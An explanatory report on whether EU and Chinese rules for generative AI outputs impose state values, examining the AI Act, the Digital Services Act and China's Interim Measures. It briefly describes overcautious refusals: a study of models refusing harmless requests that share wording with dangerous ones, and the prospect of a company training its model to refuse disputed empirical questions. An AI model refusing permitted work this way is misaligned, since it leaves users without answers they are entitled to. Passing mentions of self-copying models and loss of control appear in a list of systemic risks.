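# Whether rights-based and safety regulation of AI outputs is also a value mandate

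## What would make a rule about AI outputs a value mandate?

Output regulation is law that affects what an AI system produces or refuses to produce, either directly or through duties on the company that provides it. The European Union and China both have such laws for generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. In Europe, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act require the largest AI providers and online platforms to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks, including those to fundamental rights and democratic processes. In China, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers generative AI to the public to uphold the core socialist values, a list of twelve values the Communist Party adopted in 2012.

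Commentators usually treat Chinese and European AI rules as different in kind. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop organised by Google and two American universities, describes the Chinese rules as a way to stop content that fails to uphold "core party values", and the EU's AI Act as giving priority to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. On this view, China imposes values while Europe prevents harm. A sceptic can reply that dignity, non-discrimination and democracy are also values, which European legislators chose and companies must build their models to suit.

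Whether the sceptic has a point depends on what a value mandate is. Roughly, it is a legal requirement that an AI system's outputs conform to values the state has chosen. But "conform" is vague, and much of the disagreement comes from people reading it differently.

### How a legal duty reaches an answer

Companies shape a chatbot's answers in stages rather than writing them in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. Developers first collect an enormous amount of text and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples, and they reward outputs that human raters prefer and penalise those the raters dislike. Finally, the company builds the model into a product. ChatGPT,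 for instance, combines several models with a chat window and web access. Such products may also include a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers.

The company can also give the model a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. *TuCo* (2025), a study of what fine-tuning contributes to individual answers, reproduces the system prompt for Llama 2, an older model from Meta, which instructed the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content" and to be "socially unbiased and positive in nature". Such instructions are easy to write and can call for any kind of behavior. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) used 20 prompts in its experiments, including one that instructs the model to always refuse requests about violence, hacking or illegal activities, and another that says the model has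 no restrictions.

Refusals can also come from fine-tuning, and they are imprecise. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a model in safety fine-tuning learns from example responses both whether to answer a request and how. Those examples often open with the same stock refusal. The paper's hypothesis is that the model comes to link this refusal with the surface wording of dangerous requests, and then refuses harmless requests that share the wording. For example, it could refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

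A legislature can only put a duty on the company that trains a model, and the company then uses the tools just described. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, gives as examples filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. Companies that sign it also send the EU's AI Office the system prompt and a description of the principles they intend the model to follow and the topics they intend it to refuse. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

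The Chinese equivalent relies more on numerical thresholds. Under *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, providers are to reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter the rest. The standard suggests safety fine-tuning, and at least 90 percent of the outputs in a test sample have to be free of 31 listed risks. For testing refusals, it describes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should not. If illegal content still gets through, the Interim Measures require the provider to stop it, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and report to the authorities.

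Because the tools are largely the same in both places, a filter or a trained refusal is not evidence of a value mandate. It is also hard to infer the law from a single answer, since a chatbot may decline a question because of a statute, the company's own policy, or a training accident of the kind that *Refuse without Refusal* describes. To find out whether a state has imposed values, one has to read the rule as well as the output.

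### Three senses of the term

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should our country admit more immigrants?" The chatbot weighs labour shortages against pressure on housing, adds that the members of one ethnic group are criminals by nature, and concludes that the country should admit fewer people. Different laws would treat this answer differently.

A law that required a label on all machine-written text would be based on a value, honesty towards readers, but it would not change the wording of the text. It would be a value mandate only in the weak sense that a value motivates it.

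A law that forbids outputs demeaning people because of their ethnicity would require the company to remove the sentence about the ethnic group, but the housing argument and the conclusion could stay. This law fits the middle sense because it restricts outputs to protect a listed value, in this case equal treatment.

The last example is a law that requires chatbots to uphold the principle that immigration strengthens the nation. It would rule out the conclusion and probably put the housing argument at risk too. This law is a value mandate in the strong sense, a rule that requires outputs to affirm a doctrine, whatever its content, or forbids them to dissent from it. A law requiring chatbots to hold that immigration weakens the nation would be the same kind of mandate.

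In the weak sense, any rule that rests on a value is a value mandate, which makes the question trivial. *Statutory AI* (2026), which explores whether existing laws could serve as the standard by which one AI model judges another's outputs, starts from the premise that legal texts "aim to capture collective human values". That seems right, and it applies to all legislation. A ban on helping people make nerve agents rests on the value of human life, and copyright rests on a view about what authors deserve. European and Chinese law would both be value mandates in this sense, as would the law of every country with a penal code, whatever its content. The weak sense does rule out the lazy defence that European law contains no values at all. Whether a state can be neutral in some more modest way is a question for political philosophy.

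The dispute is about the other two senses, which differ in practice in what a user with an unwelcome opinion can still get from an AI. A user who wants the best case for fewer immigrants can get it, in civil terms, under the ban on demeaning people, but not under the law requiring outputs to affirm that immigration strengthens the nation.

The way officials interpret a rule can determine whether it is a value mandate, even if its wording stays the same. If regulators decided that every argument for lower immigration demeans somebody, a ban on demeaning outputs would in practice forbid one side of a political debate. Conversely, a statute may open with a broad doctrine that officials enforce only through a short list of specific bans. The two laws at issue both contain wording that could be read narrowly or broadly. In one English translation, Article 4 of the Interim Measures tells providers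 to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and then lists prohibited content. The law firm Sidley's version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* has "Adhere to the core socialist values, and shall not incite subversion of state power". In either version, the opening command could be read as adding to the list or merely introducing it. The European code of practice includes "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)" among the model tendencies that may give rise to systemic risk, and this phrase could also cover a little or a lot.

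A value mandate in the strong sense may require affirmation or only forbid dissent. A company can comply with a law that only forbids dissent by training its chatbot to decline the subject, but declining would breach a law that requires affirmation. A law that forbids dissent and also limits refusals is somewhere in between, since the chatbot then has to answer, though perhaps with something bland and factual. The Chinese standard does limit refusals. The model is to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered".

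An AI's answer reflects somebody's values even when no law regulates it. Meta wanted Llama 2 to be "positive in nature", and Article 5 of the Interim Measures encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". The wording is similar, but only a state's requirement can be a value mandate. That rules out Meta's goal, and even Article 5 is not a clear case, because it encourages such content without requiring it. Leaving the choice to companies also has critics. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of how European law deals with biased outputs, criticizes the new frameworks because they were not designed with the possibility in mind that chatbots might influence people's worldviews and votes. The distinction between company and state is also less clear when a law sets a broad goal and leaves the details to the company, because the company then writes the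 refusals with a regulator in mind.

### Content, viewpoint and harm

Rules in the middle sense vary, and sorting them takes a finer vocabulary. American free-speech law has a well-developed one, and its distinctions are useful anywhere, even though the law does not bind the EU or China.

A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on chatbots discussing immigration in the week before an election would be content-based, though it would silence both sides equally. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how the American constitution limits AI licensing, warns that the category has unclear boundaries for language models. Safety tests for these models mostly involve text, so a court might treat even a law requiring them as a content-based restriction.

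A viewpoint rule is narrower. It favours or disfavours outputs because of the opinion they express. For example, a law might let chatbots argue for more immigration but not for less.

A harm-based rule restricts outputs because of the injury they cause or are likely to cause, regardless of any opinion they express. If a chatbot gives an immigrant the wrong deadline for renewing a work permit and she loses her job, a law that makes the company compensate her is harm-based, and it applies no matter what the chatbot told her about immigration policy.

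A rule can aim to prevent harm and still discriminate by viewpoint, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) shows, though the case did not involve AI. In 2019 Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, citing mounting evidence that associates the practice with depression and suicide attempts. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The Court held, eight to one, that Colorado was regulating her speech by viewpoint. The law let her offer a client acceptance or help with a gender transition, but it barred her from helping a client who wanted to change in the direction the state disapproved of. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Elena Kagan added that a mirror-image law against affirming therapy would raise the same concerns, and that a law restricting content without taking a side would be a harder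 case.

According to the majority, Colorado and the dissenting judge, Ketanji Brown Jackson, did not deny that the law distinguished between viewpoints, but they disputed that this should invalidate it. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)*, Jackson relied on the states' power to regulate the practice of medicine. A commentary on the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* page likewise describes the law as a measure to protect children from a harmful practice, and objects that the Court treated professional care as expression. So a law can be "harm-based" because of why the legislature passed it and still single out speech by viewpoint.

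It helps to ask whether a rule requires proof of harm. The Court contrasted Colorado's law with an ordinary malpractice suit, in which the patient has to prove an injury and prove that the professional's breach of duty caused it. Colorado's legislature adopted its rule to prevent harm, but the state could fine a counsellor or take away her licence for expressing the view, without anyone having to show harm in the particular case. A rule can't always require proof, because a state that waited for victims before restricting instructions for nerve agents would act too late. The European code takes a middle course by having companies estimate the probability and severity of harm in advance.

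A strong mandate is always a viewpoint rule, since it privileges one doctrine. It is less clear whether every viewpoint rule is a strong mandate. A ban on promoting terrorism disfavours an opinion, yet most people would hesitate to say it imposes a doctrine. A critic could reply that "terrorism is wrong" is also a doctrine, though a very small one. If the critic is right, the difference between the middle and strong senses is partly a matter of how much political opinion a rule excludes.

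The word "harm" in a legal text also doesn't settle whether a rule is a value mandate. The Interim Measures prohibit content "harming the nation's image", and the European code's examples of risk include "radicalising" content. Both phrases describe an injury, but somebody has to decide when an opinion amounts to one.

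## What does the EU AI Act require of a model's outputs?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is essentially a product-safety law. Companies must make many AI systems safe before selling them, much as they would a lift or a toy. The EU has no general power to legislate for fundamental rights, so its legislators based the Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them set common rules for the single market. They used the same article for the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

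The list of things the product has to be safe for is unusual. In the European Commission's text of *Article 1*, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The Charter's rights include free expression, privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. Recital 1, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), adds that the rules are to be "in accordance with Union values".

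But a purpose clause imposes no duties on anyone. Whether the Act is a value mandate in more than the weak sense depends on how its operative articles would affect an actual answer, such as the chatbot's case for fewer immigrants, which includes a slur against one ethnic group.

### Banned practices

Article 5 bans some AI practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several of these bans concern surveillance or the scoring of people and have little to do with what a chatbot writes. The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), does affect outputs. It has four conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out, and all of them have to hold at once:

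1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

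The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, an explanation by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, but they show how the Commission interprets the ban. It interprets the ban broadly enough to cover unintended manipulation, because a model can learn manipulative habits from its training data or from training that rewards it for pleasing human raters.

Otherwise the Commission wants the ban read narrowly, because the fines are so high. A model that makes up a fact might not count as "deceptive" if its provider has told users about its limits and built in safeguards. The Commission is less lenient about systems intended for or used in sensitive contexts, such as health, education and elections. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

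The immigration chatbot is therefore unlikely to breach Article 5(1)(a), as long as it argues openly. Under the guidelines, significant harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a changed opinion about immigration does not easily fit any of these. The same applies to a chatbot that argues for open borders. Even the sentence about the ethnic group would not breach this article unless the chatbot used it to manipulate somebody into doing harm.

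Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Most of the Commission's examples are apolitical, such as a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. In a political example, a chatbot detects that some of its users are migrants, exploits their discontent, and pushes them towards "extremist views", including violence against groups in the country where they live.

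This example is the closest the guidelines come to a rule about opinions in discussing these two bans. A chatbot that exploited the same discontent to steer migrants towards a mainstream party would probably cause no "significant harm", so the view a chatbot promotes does matter. But violence seems to be the main reason the example counts as harmful, and the ban applies to exploiting people rather than to the view itself. A chatbot that explains an extremist ideology to a student who asks about it is not exploiting the student.

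The newest bans apply to particular kinds of output. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to market or use AI that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that an update to the image-editing tools of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users make obscene images of people, often women and minors. EU law had dealt with such images only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules, and Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026).

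The AI Act bans apps built to undress people. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, McNamara called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", but the rule is less strict for general-purpose image generators. Their providers break it only if nudified images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards such as data cleaning, output controls, filters and refusal training, and naming refusal training as a way to comply makes the law a very direct form of output regulation.

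The ban also applies regardless of what an image is meant to express. Nobody can use AI to make a photorealistic nude of a president without the president's consent, whether to mock or to admire. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish nudes made for either purpose. The legislators conceded in the preamble that the ban interferes with freedom of expression. They argued that the interference is proportionate because the ban protects the rights of others, covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and allows consensual images.

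The ban on AI nudifiers may not change much in practice. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the amendment, told Tech Policy Press that most AI providers don't want these images either and already have measures against them (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The same article points out that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

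### Labels

The European Commission's text of *Article 50* sets disclosure duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and that synthetic text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

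These duties bear on the question of value mandates because they compel a statement. A chatbot that presented itself as a human volunteer from a migrants' charity would have to stop doing so. But it has to disclose a fact about where its words come from, and the disclosure is the same whatever the words are. The duty is lighter for satire and other evidently artistic work, where the deployer must disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

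The labels have a partly political purpose. Recital 136, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links them to the duty of very large platforms, under the separate Digital Services Act, to reduce risks to elections and civic debate, including from disinformation. Even so, a story about immigrants needs the same label whether it is true or false.

### Bias and rights in high-risk systems

The Act imposes the most duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and access to public benefits. They also include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A chatbot that a political party builds to win votes is therefore high-risk, while an ordinary chatbot is not.

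The provider of a high-risk system has to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use (Article 9). The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, adopts measures against them, and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The campaign chatbot's provider would have to run the same process whether the chatbot argued for fewer immigrants or for more.

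Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, and to take measures against them. If a company that used to prefer men trains a hiring tool on its past decisions, the provider has to look for that pattern and correct it. The correction will change the tool's rankings, but the provider does not have to make the tool say that women are equally good engineers.

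American critics regard such duties as ideological, and deciding which statistical patterns count as bias does require judgement. The Act ties part of that judgement to existing discrimination law, though its phrase "negative impact on fundamental rights" is vaguer.

Companies sometimes need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find out whether a system treats groups differently. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, also lets providers and deployers of other AI systems and models use such data for this purpose, under strict conditions. For example, they may use it only if anonymised or synthetic data would not do, and they must delete it afterwards. But the European Parliament and Council added that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so Article 4a does not extend the bias duty to ordinary chatbots.

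Finally, Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, along with banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who the system will affect, what harm it might do and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, but the article does not specify which outputs are correct. Deployers must notify the authorities of the results.

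### Systemic risk

The provisions most relevant to a general chatbot's political answers apply to the general-purpose AI model behind it, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act classes the most capable of these as models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

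Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the models.

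This definition does not mention truth or political opinion. The preamble gives examples in the European Commission's text of *Recital 110*. They include major accidents, help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. They also include negative effects on democratic processes, "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content", and disinformation that threatens "democratic values and human rights". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty.

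Article 55 contains the duties. The provider has to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

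Together, these provisions could worry a defender of free speech. "False" content is a large category, and a provider that has to mitigate it might train its model to avoid disputed claims. For example, whether immigrants commit more crime than natives is an empirical question whose answer varies by country, group and type of crime. A cautious company could decide that refusing to answer is easier than answering accurately.

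The definition of systemic risk limits this, because it doesn't cover one false answer or one insult to an ethnic group. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and many kinds of false content arguably don't qualify because much weaker models can produce them too. The risk that a model could win over millions of voters through long, personalised conversations is more likely to qualify.

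The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, narrows the duty further. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a model in this group has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Only manipulation bears directly on political speech. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, in large populations or in people who make high-stakes decisions. Unlike Article 5, this description covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and persuasion as well as trickery. It applies whatever the beliefs are, so a model that could use these means to shift a whole electorate towards liberal democracy would fit it as well as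 one that could shift the electorate towards autocracy.

Beyond the four, signatories have to consider wider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and identify any that their model poses on a systemic scale. The code's examples include risks to democratic processes, non-discrimination, and freedom of expression and information, as well as risks from hateful, radicalising or false content. A company that silences one side of the immigration debate to avoid hateful content would, on a fair reading, create one listed risk while reducing another.

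The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and has to show in some other way that it complies. According to the European Parliament and Council, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory is obeying the law.

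### What applies now

The Act applies in stages, and the 2026 amendment moved several dates. The table sorts the duties by whether they specify a kind of output, a harm, or only a process.

| Duty | What it specifies | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on nudification and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | A kind of output | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosure and marking (Article 50) | A kind of output | 2 August 2026; for marking by generative systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
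| Bans on manipulation and exploitation (Article 5) | A harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Bias checks on data (Article 10) | A harm | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk (Article 55) | A harm | 2 August 2025 |
| Evaluation, incident reports and security (Article 55) | A process | 2 August 2025 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | A process | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
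| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | A process | 2 December 2027 |

Some of these duties could fit in two rows. Risk management, for example, is a process, but it addresses harms to health, safety and rights, and a provider that takes it seriously will change outputs. The legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and many of the national authorities that companies need for compliance were late.

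Enforcement of the Act has lagged behind the dates its rules took effect. National authorities could enforce the first bans in Article 5 from August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found about six months later that none had announced any action under them. The duties on general-purpose models have also applied since August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

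The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built on their provider's own model, including the best-known chatbots. The Office must publish its decisions, respect the provider's right to defend itself and comply with the Charter. How it will interpret words like "false" and "discriminatory" is still largely unknown.

### Does any provision prescribe an opinion?

No provision of the Act requires a model to affirm a political or moral doctrine, or forbids it to dissent from one. The chatbot may argue that the country should admit fewer immigrants, that the EU should not exist, that the Charter is a mistake or that the AI Act is a bad law. The bans and the duties that specify a harm are value mandates in the middle sense, because they restrict outputs to protect listed values. The labels and the purely procedural duties are mostly value mandates in the weak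 sense.

Legal scholars call the Act value-laden. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), Maarten Herbosch describes it as "value-driven" and contrasts it with an American proposal to suspend state-level AI regulation. He thinks both approaches fail by their own standards and prefers narrow procedural safeguards, such as good documentation and clear accountability, built on existing law.

He also writes that the Act obliges providers to "uphold fundamental rights", which can be misread as requiring a model to speak up for those rights. Georgios Pavlidis is more exact in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, where he argues that rights work in the Act as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers". If a high-risk system threatens someone's right to equal treatment, its provider has to act, but does not have to make the system believe in equal treatment or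 pretend to.

In keeping with its product-safety form, the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. That works reasonably well for a lift, where engineers can count failures and injuries, but less well for dignity or democracy. Somebody still has to turn those words into a test that a model can pass or fail. For high-risk systems, much of that job goes to European standards bodies. For general-purpose models, it goes first to the companies, supervised by the AI Office. So although the Act prescribes no opinion, it leaves much of the choice among values to unelected people.

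Those people have reasons to be cautious. Under Article 55, a provider would want to train away content like the sentence about the ethnic group, even though no article bans it by name. The argument about housing isn't that kind of content, but a filter may not distinguish the two. The company also has a stronger incentive to prevent hateful answers than to preserve arguments like the one about housing, because a journalist can send the AI Office a screenshot of a hateful answer but not of an argument the model never made. This is so even though the code's list of risks also includes freedom of expression.

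## What does the Digital Services Act require about disinformation and public debate?

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Unlike the AI Act, it regulates services that carry information to the public, such as social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. Its drafters had in mind posts and web pages written by people other than the service provider. But it deals more directly with elections and public debate than the AI Act does, and in August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT among the services with the heaviest duties.

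Those duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission supervises them and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Four groups of risk

Article 34 requires each of these companies to identify and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The company must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The article sorts them into four groups:

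1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The third group matters most for political speech. It covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as worded in Prighter's *Article 34*, an unofficial copy of the law. The Act does not define "civic discourse" or "systemic".

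Article 35 then requires the company to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, and to consider how those measures would affect fundamental rights. Examples in the article include changing a service's design, terms and conditions, recommendation algorithms or content moderation (deciding which posts to remove or make less visible). Independent auditors check the results.

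The company has a lot of choice in how to respond. Suppose immigrants on a social network receive so much abuse that they stop posting. The network could remove threats, or it could take steps that don't depend on what somebody wrote, such as letting users block strangers more easily or slowing down any post that spreads unusually fast.

### False but lawful content

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive or for gain, and that may cause public harm. Some of it is illegal, such as certain war propaganda, but much of it is lawful, such as claims that the Earth is flat. Under international human rights law, a state may not restrict a statement merely because it is false.

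Disinformation appears in the Act's preamble, not in any of the four groups. Recital 84 says companies should also pay attention to information that is not illegal but contributes to systemic risks, including misleading or deceptive content. So if a false claim that immigrants commit most of a country's crimes reaches millions of voters before an election, the platform has to consider it in its risk assessment, even if the claim is lawful. The Act is much less clear about what the platform then has to do about the claim.

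The concept of disinformation fits chatbots badly. When a chatbot makes up a crime statistic, usually nobody intended to deceive, so the answer is misinformation rather than disinformation. Article 34 probably still applies to the company, because it covers risks from the design and functioning of a service as well as from its misuse.

### The code and the election guidelines

Two formally voluntary documents give companies a better idea of what the Commission expects. The U.S. House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) quotes many of the relevant passages. It is an interim staff report that treats the whole Act as a censorship law.

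The older of the two, now called the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, began in 2018 as a set of pledges by companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter. A 2022 revision expanded it to 44 commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to have policies against both misinformation and disinformation. Twitter left in 2023. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code's integration into the Digital Services Act. According to the code's preamble, compliance "should be considered as a possible risk mitigation measure" under Article 35, so a company can cite the code when the Commission asks what it has done to reduce risks.

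The second document, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), deals with risks to elections. According to the House Judiciary Committee's quotations, the guidelines recommend that companies make disinformation less prominent and label posts that fact-checkers have identified as disinformation. They also recommend "inoculation measures", which prepare users for false stories they are likely to see.

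The guidelines explicitly cover generative AI. They recommend that companies adapt their terms and conditions to "significantly decrease the reach and impact" of AI-generated content that depicts disinformation or misinformation, and that they limit the amplification of deceptive AI content. This is easy to apply to a fake video in which an election official announces the wrong polling date, but harder to apply to an AI-made cartoon that blames immigrants for housing prices, because the cartoon mixes a factual claim with an opinion.

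In one exchange reported by the House Judiciary Committee, the Commission sent TikTok a formal request in March 2024 for information about AI-generated content. It asked for the company's internal guidelines and its procedures for viral content, and suggested that such content might harm human dignity. TikTok replied that it planned to moderate AI-generated content at scale with automated systems, and to make content less visible if it was "potentially misleading". The Commission had only asked questions, but TikTok's category could include a good deal of lawful satire.

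### How the Act reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to Schumacher (2026) in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

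The legal reasoning depends on web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT has let users do this since OpenAI added a search function. The function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, but they are only part of ChatGPT's audience.

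When a user asks ChatGPT whether the country should admit more immigrants, it may search the web, select some sites, weigh them, and cite a few. This resembles how a search engine ranks results, and it can raise the same concerns. For example, a chatbot that always cited the same two newspapers could harm media pluralism, which Article 34 lists among the fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data-access rules to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI in the same way.

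It is unclear whether the additional duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the designation does not appear to separate its functions. They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its private messages. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as one.

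The narrow reading would have an odd result. ChatGPT could write the same sentence about immigrants twice in one conversation, and the Digital Services Act's risk duties would apply only to the version it wrote after looking at a website. The AI Act's duties on the underlying model would apply to both. The broad reading avoids this inconsistency, but it stretches a law about search engines and user posts to cover text that ChatGPT generates itself.

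It is also not yet known what the Commission will expect OpenAI to do about political answers. Microsoft's search engine Bing offers a possible precedent. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Microsoft told the Commission in 2025 that it was expanding Bing's "classifiers", which trigger what the company calls a defensive search intervention and steer users away from certain content. A chatbot could do this less visibly, since its user sees a finished answer rather than a list of links with some missing.

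Grok comes under the Act by another route, because it operates on X, a very large platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The Commission's announcement focused on illegal content, such as manipulated sexual images, rather than political opinions in Grok's output.

### What the Commission may demand

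Since before the Act applied, critics have warned that it would turn the Commission into a "Ministry of Truth". Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, thinks the Act gives the Commission no such role, although he accepts that somebody could abuse the Act.

Husovec argues that Article 34 mostly sets a procedure, so requiring companies to study a very wide range of risks does little harm. But Article 35 requires them to act, and a public authority that makes companies act against speech needs a legal basis. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, only a law can limit free expression. Parliaments have passed laws against some kinds of content, and the Act helps to enforce them, but it doesn't authorise the Commission to write new ones.

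Husovec argues that if the Commission ordered platforms to suppress a lawful opinion, it would overstep its powers both by acting as a legislature and by taking over decisions that the member states never delegated to it. That the restriction was mild or proportionate would not be a defense, because the Commission would have no authority to impose it at all.

From this he derives a red line. When a risk comes solely from illegal content, the Commission may make demands that depend on what the content says, such as targets for removing it. When lawful content is also involved, the Commission has to stay neutral about content. It can still ask for quite a lot:

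- "circuit breakers" that slow down any post that spreads very fast;
- limits on inauthentic behaviour and on unusually influential accounts;
- tools that give users more control over what they see;
- media literacy measures, labels and fact-checking.

If none of this works, the Commission can pass the evidence to parliaments, which may change the law. Husovec applies the same limit in a crisis, when the Act lets the Commission move faster. He also doubts that the codes of conduct should contain targets aimed at lawful opinions, such as a commitment to cut off advertising money to all "pro-Kremlin disinformation".

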